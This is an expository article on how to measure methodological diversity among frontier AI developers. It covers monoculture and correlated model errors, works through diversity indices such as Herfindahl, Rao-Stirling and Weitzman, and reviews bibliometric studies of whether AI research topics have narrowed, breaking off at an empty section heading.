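# Measuring Methodological Diversity Among Frontier AI Developers

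## What methodological diversity means and why people measure it

In artificial intelligence, methodological diversity is the degree to which developers differ in how they build their systems. It matters most among frontier developers, or labs, which are organisations such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train models at or near the highest current capability. Competing labs may use similar methods, so a customer who buys from two of them as a precaution may end up with two very similar systems.

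Several groups have practical reasons to measure methodological diversity. Engineers who use one model to check another's work need a checker that makes different mistakes. Insurers need to know whether many customers would file claims at the same time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) distinguishes single points of failure, where one broken component brings down everything that depends on it, from correlation risk, where one external trigger harms otherwise independent deployments all at once. Research funders worry about a field settling on one approach too early. Because labs keep much of their training process secret, outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence to measure diversity.

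### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that represent these strengths are called the model's weights. The developer chooses a design and a training procedure, and training determines the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, describes model development as a series of stages, and a lab has choices to make at each one.

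The architecture is the layout of the network. Most leading models use the transformer, which has an "attention" mechanism that helps the model focus on the most relevant parts of its input. Developers gather training data, much of it from across the internet, and filter out duplicates and harmful material. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and a language model typically learns to predict the next word. In optimisation, an algorithm compares a batch of predictions with the actual text and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Pretraining uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

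Post-training then turns this base model into something people can use. Developers show the model worked examples, reward it for answers that people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback), or reward it for answers that a program can check, as in mathematics and coding. They can also train it on the outputs of a stronger model, a method called distillation. Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation complicates comparisons of labs because it can make two models alike even when their developers made very different choices earlier.

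At deployment, the developer adds tools, filters and a user interface. Customers use a closed model through an application programming interface (API). Their software sends text to the developer's computers and receives the answer, while the weights stay with the developer. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and inspect its architecture, but they still cannot see how the model was developed. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), full openness would also require releasing the training data, code and documentation.

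Two labs can use the same method at one stage of development and different methods at another. Both might pretrain a transformer on much the same text, then one might train it further mainly on human preferences and the other mainly on problems with checkable answers. It is hard to infer these choices from the finished models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions whose outcomes were known. The errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The paper offers three possible causes, each from a different stage: overlapping training data, similar human-feedback training, and the shared transformer design. The correlation is not enough to distinguish between them. Part of the correlation also arises because each model's error is its forecast minus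 the same outcome. Forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had learned nothing from each other.

### Topics, methods and outputs

Writers on this subject often use "homogenisation" for several different properties. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, defines it as a convergence of "outputs, processes, or architectures". Writers also often use the word for a convergence of research interests. Each of these kinds of convergence needs separate evidence.

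Topic diversity is the variety of subjects that researchers study. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) measured it across a large collection of preprints, and patents can be used in a similar way. Both sources are plentiful and public, but they are only indirect evidence of what goes into a lab's products, because a lab can publish on a subject that plays no part in its models and publish nothing about the technique it values most.

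Method diversity is the variation in the choices labs make at the stages above, as far as developers disclose them in technical reports and the files of open-weight models. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) discusses homogenisation in this sense. It describes how machine learning let many applications share a learning algorithm, deep learning let them share an architecture, and from about 2019 language applications came to share the model itself. The paper raises the concern that every application would inherit the defects of the few models underneath. Whether those few models resemble one another is a further question, which a comparison of frontier labs has to answer.

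Output diversity concerns what finished models say and do. Anyone with API access can collect evidence of it by asking each model the same questions. To compare thousands of answers, researchers usually turn each one into an embedding, a list of numbers built so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. They usually compare two embeddings by cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries divided by the product of their lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For example, the cosine similarity of (3, 4) and (4, 3) is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, and that of (3, 4) and (4, −3) is 0. Embeddings work equally well for paper abstracts, which may be one reason people shift from discussing research topics to discussing model outputs without noticing.

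Answers with the same meaning can come from different processes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested whether this difference matters. They gave 100 open-ended prompts to 38 models and measured the distance between every pair of models in two ways. The first was distance in meaning (1 minus cosine similarity), which ranged only from 0.159 to 0.388. The second used file compression. If two answers compress much better together than apart, they share patterns in their wording and order. Tieman and Markou then looked for cases on ten separate benchmarks where both models gave the same wrong answer. With capability held equal, distance in meaning had no detectable relation to shared error (a rank correlation of −0.019). Pairs further apart by compression tended to share fewer errors, with a correlation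 of −0.148, or −0.216 when meaning was also held equal. This association is modest, but it shows that comparing only the meaning of models' answers can miss something about how they fail. The compression score is still a measurement of outputs, and Tieman and Markou do not present it as a measurement of the models' internal processes.

### Why diversity might be worth having

Klinger and colleagues give three reasons to preserve technological diversity. The first is resilience. If a dominant design turns out to have a serious defect, a field with no active alternatives has nothing to switch to. They compare this to the combustion engine, which societies came to rely on before they recognised its effect on the climate. The second reason is inclusion, because deep learning suits advertising and media, which have abundant data, better than education, which has less, or medicine, where an opaque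 decision can do great harm. The third is creativity, since new techniques often recombine old ones. For example, AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined deep reinforcement learning with a traditional method of searching through possible moves.

They also explain why markets tend not to supply this diversity. A popular design attracts compatible hardware, software and skills, which make it even more popular. A firm that keeps developing an unfashionable alternative pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit. Klinger and colleagues concede that some variety may still be worthless, because it can reflect inertia or researchers' lack of equipment for better methods.

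In *Should attention be all we need?*, Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022) draw on scientific practice to argue that when different methods reach the same answer, confidence in it rises, even if nobody knows which method to trust. A field with only one method loses that check. They also doubt that designs always win on merit. Transformers overtook convolutional networks, an older design, in image recognition, but some of their lead came from engineering improvements that had little to do with attention. Convolutional networks became competitive again on large image datasets once researchers applied the same improvements to them.

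### Monoculture

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses "algorithmic monoculture" for a situation in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single pathogen can destroy a crop that has no variety. The paper's main result is that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even without a shock comparable to a pathogen.

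In their model two firms each hire one candidate, choosing in random order. A firm can rank the candidates with its own staff or buy a more accurate ranking from a vendor who sells the identical list to both. Write F(A) for the expected quality of the first hire if that firm uses the algorithm and F(H) if it uses its own staff. Write S(A,H) for the second hire when the first firm used the algorithm and the second its staff, and so on for the other combinations. Now suppose the algorithm is just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it does equally well either way:

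F(A) + S(A,A) = F(H) + S(A,H)

The left side is also the total quality of the hires when both firms use the algorithm. If both used their own staff instead, the total would be F(H) + S(H,H), which is larger because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind, making S(H,H) greater than S(A,H). If the algorithm improves very slightly, both firms strictly prefer it, but their combined hires are still worse than they would be without it.

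The proof assumes certain conditions on the errors in the rankings. These conditions hold in several standard models, but a near-perfect algorithm would remove the loss. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a tight bound on the damage in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. The proof is therefore better evidence that sharing an algorithm can do harm than that the harm is large.

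Frontier labs do not all sell one identical list, so for them monoculture needs a wider meaning, which is a state in which nominally independent developers or models are so alike that they share weaknesses. Counting suppliers will not detect it. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated with each other than two weak models from the same company. Agreement alone does not establish monoculture either. If two unconnected models each answer 80% of questions correctly, they will both be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, so they will match on 68% by chance. Monoculture means agreement beyond some such baseline, and in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that the choice of baseline is unavoidably the analyst's own.

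### The case for sameness

Some people on AI safety forums think it is lucky that the labs are so similar. If everyone trains transformers on internet text, safety researchers have one kind of system to understand instead of perhaps a dozen. Fishman and Hancox-Li, despite their doubts, also see a benefit in shared tools, which let techniques and people move more easily between fields. The forum posters further argue that if four labs use four methods instead of one, there are four chances that a method is disastrously dangerous, and one such method may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Their argument has the odd implication that secrecy adds to the danger, because it lets the labs' methods diverge.

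A small calculation shows where the two sides part. Give each lab's method a 10% chance of a fatal flaw:

| | Flaws independent | Flaw fully shared |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of four labs has it | 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34% | 10% |
| All four labs have it | 0.1⁴ = 0.01% | 10% |

The expected number of flawed labs is 0.4 in both columns; correlation changes only how likely the labs are to fail together. Most of the disagreement is about which kind of harm to plan for. If a single failure anywhere is irreversible, the top row matters, and sameness cuts the risk by more than two thirds. If society needs at least one system that works, or one model to catch another's errors, the bottom row matters, and sameness multiplies the risk by a thousand.

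The example also holds the 10% fixed, although sharing a method could change the risk in either direction. Concentrated study might make a common method safer, but attackers can also use one trick against every lab that shares it. For four independent methods to match the 10% in the top row, each would need a risk of about 2.6%, so diversity would have to make each lab much safer to be the better option on that criterion.

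Real systems fall between the two columns. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a classic 1986 experiment, replacing the human programmers with AI coding agents that used models from several companies. They ran 48 of the resulting programs, all written to one specification, on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, where independence predicted about 115. Redundancy still helped. On average, single programs failed 387 times, while groups of three deciding by majority vote failed 131 times. Much of that gain was due to one very bad program with 10,469 failures. Without it, the single-program average would be about 173. Many of the shared failures came from the same geometry mistake, in which agents from different companies computed the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle enclosing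 them. These agents had all made the mistake on a hard passage in the specification, so even a strong correlation between models is not, without more evidence, a sign that their makers built them the same way.

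## Choosing the labs, the categories and the index

To score the diversity of frontier labs' methods, one must decide which labs to include, how much weight to give each one, how to sort methods into categories, and which formula to use. Reasonable people can disagree about all of these choices, and the choices can determine whether measured diversity rises or falls.

### Which labs, and how much each one counts

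There is no agreed rule for how close a lab must be to the highest capability to count as a frontier lab. A strict cut-off leaves only a few labs, so adding or removing one can change the result. A looser cut-off also admits labs that train largely on the outputs of a leading lab's models, which increases the number of labs without necessarily adding a method.

It can also be unclear where one lab ends and another begins. Klinger and colleagues had this problem when matching papers to institutions. One of their databases listed DeepMind's papers under Google, and another had no entry for OpenAI. They took both labs' papers from the labs' websites instead, and treated DeepMind as separate from Google even though they knew the two sometimes wrote papers together. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group. A study that counts labs over time would record the merger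 as a loss of diversity, even if every researcher went on working as before.

Counting models instead of labs also mixes comparisons within a company with comparisons between companies. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues re-examined the claim that chatbots give nearly identical answers. They used six models from Anthropic, five from OpenAI and four from Google. In 31 of the 105 possible pairs, both models come from the same company. That is fine for their study, which was about models, but a study of labs would have to separate these pairs from the rest.

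The next decision is how much weight to give each lab. Suppose labs X and Y use one method and lab Z uses another. Counting every lab equally gives Z's method a third of the field. Weighting labs by computing power gives it 10% if Z has 10% of the computing power, and weighting them by users gives it 70% if Z's products have 70% of the users. Counting papers gives it no share if Z publishes nothing.

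The right weight for each lab depends on the purpose of the index. Equal weights suit a research funder who wants to know how many separate approaches are under way. An insurer would care more about the number of users, because it determines how many people a single flaw would reach. Weighting by compute shows where the effort goes, although outsiders usually have to estimate compute. Papers are the easiest to count, but weighting by them gives the most secretive labs the least weight.

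### How finely to sort the methods

*A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (2025) describes diversity as a property of a system whose elements fall into categories. In ecology, the elements are animals or plants and the categories are species. For AI labs, the elements might be papers, patents or training runs, and the categories might be families of methods. There is no standard list of method families, whereas species are more or less natural categories.

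Nearly all the leading labs are the same if the only category is "trains a transformer", and they are all different if each lab's exact recipe is a category. Both results depend only on how the categories are drawn. Everyday names for categories can also mislead. Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, compares an electricity system that runs on lignite, brown coal, oil and gas with one that runs on coal, nuclear and renewable energy. The first system is less diverse, even though it has four categories and the second has three. "Renewable energy" could also become half a dozen categories if wind, solar, tidal and so on were listed separately.

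Even when software does the sorting, people still choose what to keep. Klinger and colleagues used a program that found 750 topics in AI papers. They removed 193, mostly very common topics made up of generic academic phrases, along with some that were hard to interpret. That made sense for their purpose, but in a study of sameness, a rule against very common topics could remove a technique precisely because everyone uses it.

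Schaeffer and colleagues show how much such rules can matter. They asked their 15 models for a metaphor about time and sorted the 750 answers by what each compared time to. By a measure explained below, the answers contained the equivalent of 6.23 equally common comparisons. But some answers listed several metaphors, and when the researchers kept only the answers with a single metaphor, the figure fell to 1.86. They also note that merging "ocean" and "tide" into "river", or dividing "river" into smaller categories, would change the figure.

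The reason for measuring diversity can help determine how fine the categories should be. Someone who worries about a defect in the attention mechanism needs to separate designs that use attention from those that do not, and finer distinctions add little. It also helps to choose the categories before looking at the results, and to repeat the calculation with coarser and finer ones.

### Variety, balance and disparity

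Stirling found that people in fields from ecology to finance mean some combination of three properties when they talk about diversity. Variety is the number of kinds, balance is how evenly the elements fall across those kinds, and disparity is how different the kinds are from one another. Increasing any one of these increases diversity if the other two stay the same.

None of these properties is enough on its own to measure diversity. Twenty species of beetle make a less diverse community than a smaller number of species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals. Similarly, an energy supply that gets 90% of its power from one of three very different sources may be less diverse than one that draws equally on three more similar sources.

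The formulas that follow all use one invented example. Suppose that labs put 70% of their post-training work into human ratings, 10% into checkable problems, and 20% into AI ratings, where another model judges instead of people. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common), human ratings and AI ratings are 0.1 apart, and each is 0.9 from checkable problems.

### Formulas that use only the shares

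The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squared shares, where pᵢ is the share of family i:

Σ pᵢ² = 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54

This is the probability that two randomly chosen pieces of work belong to the same family, so a higher value means less diversity. US regulators use the same index to judge how concentrated a market is. Shannon entropy rises with diversity instead. It measures how uncertain someone would be about which family a randomly chosen piece of work belongs to:

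−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ = 0.802

These numbers are hard to interpret as amounts of diversity. Jost (2006), in *Entropy and diversity*, compares a community of eight equally common species with one of sixteen. Most people would call the larger one twice as diverse, but its entropy is 4 bits instead of 3. Jost therefore converts each index into an effective number, the number of equally common kinds that would give the same score. For entropy the conversion is e^0.802 = 2.23, and for the Herfindahl index it is 1/0.54 = 1.85. So the example is about as diverse as a field with two equally common families.

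Both results come from one formula, which ecologists call the Hill number of order q:

D = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

The order q sets how much weight rare families get. At q = 0 every family counts equally, and the result is 3. At q = 2 the formula gives the Herfindahl version, 1.85, in which small families matter little. The formula is undefined at q = 1, but it approaches the entropy version, 2.23, as q gets close to 1. As q grows without limit, only the largest family matters and the result approaches 1/0.7 = 1.43. A low order is better for checking whether alternatives are still in use anywhere, and a high order is better for measuring how exposed the field is to a flaw in its most common method.

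Very different fields can have the same effective number. A field with two families at 64% and 36% also has an effective number of 1.85 under the Herfindahl version, so Schaeffer and colleagues read the effective number alongside the share of the largest category.

All these formulas leave out disparity. They would give the same answers whether AI ratings and human ratings had nothing in common or were the same thing under different names. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) points out this weakness in Hill numbers and notes that they also assume the shares are known. For work inside a secretive lab, the shares are often guesses.

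Researchers still use the simpler formulas. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) uses Shannon entropy to measure the mix of disciplines that AI subfields draw on. It describes entropy as sufficient for a comparison on that scale and leaves measures that include distances between categories to future work. Using entropy alone is easier to defend for whole disciplines than for training methods, where the question may be whether two methods with different names really differ.

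### Adding the distances

The Rao-Stirling index multiplies the shares of each pair of families by the distance dᵢⱼ between them, and adds up the results:

Σ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ = 2 × (0.7 × 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.19

The 2 is there because Rao's version counts each pair in both orders. The result is the average distance between two randomly chosen pieces of work. If all three families were a distance of 1 apart, it would be 0.46, which is 1 minus the Herfindahl index. Nearly all of the drop from 0.46 to 0.19 comes from recognising that human ratings and AI ratings are similar. Stirling counts each pair only once, which would give 0.095 here, so anyone comparing published scores has to check which version each one uses.

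This index also has an effective number. *How to partition diversity* (Reeve, Leinster and colleagues, 2014) uses a version of the Hill number that adds the shares of similar kinds to each kind's own share, weighted by similarity. With similarity defined as 1 minus distance, human ratings count as 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.89 of the field instead of 0.7. At order 2 the effective number is 1/(1 − 0.19) = 1.23, compared with 1.85 if distances are ignored. At order 0, where each family would otherwise count fully, it is 1.55 instead of 3.

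These formulas can also treat each lab as a category. The shares are the labs' shares of users, and the distances are the differences between their methods. Three equally popular labs whose methods are all 0.1 apart count as only 1.07 effective labs.

Stirling suggests scoring each option on a list of attributes and measuring the distance between the resulting points. These distances are the weak point of his formula, because people can disagree about which attributes belong on the list and how much each should count. He therefore offers the formula as a way to test assumptions rather than as a final measure. His general version raises the distance to a power α and the product of the shares to a power β. Setting α to 0 removes the distances, setting β to 0 removes the shares, and setting both to 0 leaves a count of pairs. An analyst can try several settings and see whether a conclusion still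 holds.

Stirling also wanted the score to be highest when the shares are equal. This holds when all the distances are equal, but not in the example, where equal thirds would score 0.42 and a split of 25% human ratings, 25% AI ratings and 50% checkable problems would score 0.46. The higher score makes some sense, because the two kinds of rating are nearly duplicates, but it means the index can rise while balance falls. Leydesdorff (2018), in *Diversity and interdisciplinarity*, argues that Rao-Stirling leaves open how variety and balance should combine. He proposes measuring variety, balance and disparity separately, each on a scale from 0 to 1, before combining them.

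Distances between pairs can also hide what the whole group has in common. van Dam (2019), in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, gives an example that applies easily to AI. Two fields each have three equally common method families, and each family consists of three techniques. In the first field, all three families share one technique, while in the second, each pair of families shares a different one. Any two families in the same field therefore have exactly one technique in common, so the Rao-Stirling index is the same for both fields. Van Dam's own measure is based on techniques across the whole field and gives 2.08 for the first and 1.89 for the second, because the first contains seven different techniques and the second only six. Someone worried about monoculture might reverse that ranking, since a flaw in the technique common to the first field's families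 would affect all three.

### Weitzman diversity

Weitzman (1992), in *On Diversity*, built a measure from distances alone. A single kind has a diversity of zero. For a larger set S, the measure is

V(S) = the largest value, over every member i, of V(S without i) + the distance from i to its nearest neighbour in the rest

In the example, human and AI ratings together have a diversity of 0.1. Adding checkable problems, which are 0.9 from the nearer of the two, brings the total to 1.0. If all the distances were 1, the total would be 2. The total doesn't depend on the shares, so it would still be 1.0 if only one project in a thousand used checkable problems.

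In *What to Preserve?* (1993), Weitzman applied the measure to the 15 species of wild crane, using genetic distances. The Siberian crane is 107 units from its nearest relative and the hooded crane only 7, so losing the Siberian crane would reduce diversity much more. The same reasoning can help identify which of the labs' methods would be hardest to replace if abandoned, but it is less useful for judging what most labs do. Klinger and colleagues point out that a very concentrated field can score highly if it has a long tail of unusual minority topics. They used Weitzman's measure alongside the Rao-Stirling index and measures of balance, each with three settings, to check that their findings on AI papers did not depend on one formula.

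Under this measure, a new method can also add more diversity to a field that already has more methods, although one would expect it to add less. Suppose methods A and B are 0.1 apart, and a new method is 0.8 from A and 0.9 from B. Adding it increases diversity by 0.8 if the field has only A, but by 0.9 if the field has both A and B.

### What happens when categories merge or split

Suppose one analyst treats human ratings and AI ratings as one family. Another splits human ratings into two equal halves, those from paid raters and those from ordinary users, and places the halves 0.05 apart. All other distances stay the same.

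| Families | Herfindahl | Effective number (entropy) | Effective number (Herfindahl) | Rao-Stirling | Weitzman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original three | 0.54 | 2.23 | 1.85 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Both kinds of rating merged | 0.82 | 1.38 | 1.22 | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| Human ratings split in two | 0.30 | 3.62 | 3.39 | 0.20 | 1.05 |

The effective number by entropy ranges from 1.38 to 3.62, even though the labs have done nothing differently. Splitting every family in half would double both effective numbers, whatever the shares. Jost considers this a virtue, because twice as many kinds should mean twice the diversity. It is risky when the kinds are training methods, because it is easy to invent a new name for a small variation.

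The indices that include distance change much less. If human ratings and AI ratings had been identical, with a distance of 0, merging them would not have changed the Rao-Stirling index. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* lists this as a property that a good diversity measure should have. But this protection depends on accurate distances. If the second analyst had placed the two halves of human ratings at the maximum distance of 1, the index would have risen to 0.435.

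### Within labs, between labs and across the field

A single score for the whole field combines the range of methods inside each lab with the differences between labs. Ecologists separate these when they compare plots of forest. They call diversity within a plot alpha, diversity between plots beta, and the diversity of all the plots together gamma. For labs, the calculation with entropy has three steps:

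1. Work out the entropy of each lab's shares, take the weighted average across labs, and convert it to an effective number. This is alpha.
2. Combine all the labs' work, work out the entropy of the combined shares, and convert that. This is gamma.
3. Divide gamma by alpha to get beta.

Beta is 1 if all the labs have the same mix of methods, and it equals the number of labs if they have equal weights and no methods in common. The labs' entropies should be averaged before they are converted to effective numbers, because an average of the effective numbers can be larger than gamma, which would mean that a typical lab was more diverse than the whole field.

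The figures below are for two labs of equal weight in two different years. The shares are listed in the order human ratings, AI ratings and checkable problems. The calculation leaves out the distances between these three categories.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lab 1's shares | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
| Lab 2's shares | 0.1, 0.9, 0 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 |
| Within labs (alpha) | 1.38 | 2.97 |
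| Between labs (beta) | 1.44 | 1.01 |
| Whole field (gamma) | 2.00 | 2.99 |

Both labs became broader between year 1 and year 2, and so did the field as a whole. Measured across the whole field, diversity rose by half. But the two labs had quite different specialities in year 1 and were almost the same by year 2, so a customer who buys from both as a precaution would be worse off.

Something similar has happened in the American economy. Van Dam found from census data that the effective number of industries grew from about 10 in 1850 to about 80 in 1960 as workers spread across more of them. But the industries also came to employ a more similar mix of occupations. After allowing for that overlap, the effective number fell from about 10 in 1850 to about 4 in 2000.

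Some measures of similarity can make groups with nothing in common look alike. Jost imagines 50 equally common bird species in Costa Rica and another 50 in Indonesia, with no species in common. Dividing the average entropy of the two places by their combined entropy gives 0.85, which suggests high similarity. The same calculation with 1 minus the Herfindahl index gives 0.99. With effective numbers the ratio is 0.50, the lowest possible value for two places of equal weight. Two labs with many small projects each could look almost identical for the same reason, even if they had no projects in common.

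The within-lab and between-lab parts of the Rao-Stirling index add up to the total instead of multiplying. If all the distances in the two-lab example are 1, year 1 has 0.18 within labs and 0.32 between them, for a total of 0.50. Year 2 has 0.66 within labs and 0.005 between them, for a total of 0.665. Schaeffer and colleagues used this approach on their models' metaphors, measuring distance as 1 minus the cosine similarity of the embeddings. The average within a model was about 0.19 and the total was about 0.34, so differences between models made up roughly 0.15, or 44% of the total. The between-model score in their charts is higher, at about 0.18, because it compares only the direction of each model's average answer. That score and the within-model score therefore don't add up exactly to the total.

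According to Jost, there is no agreed way to average 1 minus the Herfindahl index across groups with different weights, and he advises against using it to separate alpha from beta diversity in that case. Entropy works with any weights, so it is the safer choice for someone who weights labs by their number of users. But Reeve and colleagues found no consensus on the best way to divide up diversity in general.

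Reeve and colleagues' method also gives each group a separate score, which can show which lab is the unusual one. Suppose three equally weighted labs use only two methods. Two of the labs split their work 80% to 20%, and the third splits its work 20% to 80%. Beta for the three together is 1.19, which doesn't show which lab differs from the others. On the measure of how well each lab represents the field, where 1 is a perfect match, the two similar labs score 0.91 and the third scores 0.72. Most of the difference between labs comes from the third, and if it adopted the others' mix, beta would fall to 1.

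## Measuring topics and methods in published papers

Applying these formulas to real labs requires a record of what each lab works on. Published papers are the most plentiful public record, and bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, has a fairly standard way of using them. Researchers collect papers, pick out the ones about AI, match the authors to organisations, sort the papers into topics and calculate diversity. When they compare groups, they draw samples of equal size. Klinger and colleagues did all of this, so their study is a good example. Their data end in August 2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, so their results describe an earlier period.

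### Finding the papers and their authors

Klinger and colleagues downloaded all 1.84 million articles on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. The oldest was from 1986. Authors file their articles under subject categories, and four of these (artificial intelligence, machine learning, neural and evolutionary computing, and statistical machine learning) held just under 89,000 articles. To find AI papers filed elsewhere, such as an astronomy paper that uses a neural network, the researchers looked for terms that were unusually common in the four categories and added articles from other categories that used those terms unusually often.

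The choice of source affects which companies show up. Companies often post papers online without formally publishing them, so a database of journal articles would miss most of what they write. In a sample of about 9,250 papers with public code, Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, found that 23.2% of papers by purely academic teams were formally published, compared with 4.7% of papers by purely industrial teams. Conference data are skewed too. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, collected 20,549 papers from AAAI and IJCAI, two general AI conferences. Microsoft Research Asia had 612 papers written jointly with universities and Google had 57, although Google was among the five most active companies in Klinger and colleagues' data.

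Klinger and colleagues then identified where each article's authors worked. They looked up its title in Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of publications, and matched the institutions listed there to a register that classifies them as companies, universities or other types. This worked for just over a million articles, leaving more than 40% with no institution. The process also produced errors for DeepMind and OpenAI, which the researchers corrected by hand.

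Language models can now do some of this work. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to sort AI preprints by the type of institution behind them. On 100 papers they checked by hand, the model was right 87% of the time, or 93% when it could also see the authors' email domains. But missing data could change the results considerably, because 16,462 of the 44,832 papers from 2025 had no affiliation that the model could use. The researchers read 50 of these and judged that 30% were joint work by companies and universities. Applying that rate to all the papers without usable affiliations would raise the share of joint papers in 2025 from 17% to about 28%.

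### Turning papers into topics

A topic model is a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Klinger and colleagues used one that builds a network from the words in the papers' abstracts and divides it into communities. One of its topics includes terms such as "privacy", "private" and "differential privacy". The model then assigns each paper a mix of topics, perhaps 40% privacy and 20% medical imaging.

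The distances between topics were based on how often they appeared in the same papers. This is easy to calculate, but it doesn't quite measure how different two techniques are. Researchers often compare rival techniques in a single paper, which would make the rivals look close. Two nearly identical techniques could look far apart if one community used the first and another used the second.

Klinger and colleagues then calculated three indices, each with three settings. For balance, they used the Herfindahl index of all topics, the Herfindahl index of each paper's main topic, and Shannon entropy. For Weitzman diversity, they used three definitions of distance. For the Rao-Stirling index, they varied both the shares and the distances.

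Samples of equal size matter because a larger sample of papers will contain more topics even if the research is no more varied. Suppose a field has 100 equally common topics and each paper covers one. A random sample of *n* papers will contain, on average, 100 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ) different topics, or about 39 for 50 papers and 99 for 500. Comparing a small lab with a large one without correcting for this would almost automatically make the large lab look more diverse.

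### Whether the field narrowed

Diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017 on, as measured by the balance and Rao-Stirling indices. Weitzman diversity, which ignores the topics' shares, followed a smoother path and mostly levelled off earlier. Under one setting it rose late and then dropped in 2020, but that year's data are incomplete.

The researchers tested these results in three ways. They widened their definition of AI to include papers with citation links to a sample of 10,000 papers already in the collection. They replaced the topic model with latent Dirichlet allocation, an older and more common one. They also built a collection with exactly 1,000 papers from each year from 2010 to 2020, because 60% of their AI papers dated from after 2018, which could have skewed the topics towards recent interests. They ran each test 20 times, with between 200 and 400 topics. The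 general pattern of growth followed by stagnation remained, with a decline in some versions.

That is decent evidence that AI research stopped broadening, but weaker evidence that it narrowed. The charts also don't show how large the changes were, because the researchers rescaled every series to make their shapes comparable.

Even the earlier growth is in some doubt. Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, sorted 494,311 papers from AI journals and conferences into 150 topics. They measured inequality between topics with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all topics are the same size and approaches 1 when one topic dominates. Inequality fell until about 2012 and then rose. They describe this as consistent with the narrowing that Klinger and colleagues found, which is true for the years after 2017. But the two studies found opposite trends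 from 2012 to 2017, since rising inequality means falling balance.

One possible explanation is that the studies drew on different populations. Zhou and colleagues used a fixed list of journals and conferences, whereas anyone in a suitable field can start posting on arXiv. If computer vision researchers took up arXiv during those years, its AI papers would have become more varied even if nobody's research had changed. Sampling 1,000 papers from each year would not remove this effect, because it equalises the number of papers but not the mix of people posting them.

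Neither study covers the period of large language models. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.5 million papers in five disciplines from 2015 to 2025. It compared papers by vocabulary instead of topic, using the Jensen-Shannon distance. This is the square root of the difference between the entropy of two papers' words combined and the average of their separate entropies. If one paper's words are half "attention" and half "data", and another's are half "attention" and half "reward", each paper has an entropy of 1 bit and the combination has 1.5, so the distance is √0.5 ≈ 0.71. Papers with no words in common have a distance of 1.

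The average distance between computer science papers fell almost linearly over the decade, while the averages for physics and mathematics barely changed. The decline began well before ChatGPT and has been slightly slower since 2021. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute it to computer scientists concentrating on areas such as deep learning and generative AI. But the average would also fall if researchers in other areas of computer science, such as databases and networking, took up AI, even if AI research itself remained as varied as before.

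The same study shows that boilerplate can distort text-based measures. Biomedical papers also seemed to be converging, especially after 2022, but much of the convergence came from standard statements about licensing and authors' roles. When Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 stock phrases, the trend became much flatter. They did this only for the biomedical papers. Computer science papers have also become more alike in format, with one common seven-section layout rising from 1% to 19% of papers, so some of their convergence could have the same cause.

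*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counts topics in 80,814 AI papers from five leading conferences between 2017 and 2025. Up to 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model". That number rose to 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025, or about 19% of that year's papers. Papers on diffusion models, which generate images and other data, rose from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025.

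This concentration is striking, but Khanbayov and Kurban did not calculate a diversity index, and its value would depend heavily on the categories used. The stricter label "large language models" fits only about 1,296 of the 2025 papers. The broad group includes fast-growing subjects such as agents, reasoning and retrieval (letting a model look things up). An analyst who treats all of these as one topic would probably find that AI research has narrowed since 2022, but one who separates them might not.

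### Companies compared with universities

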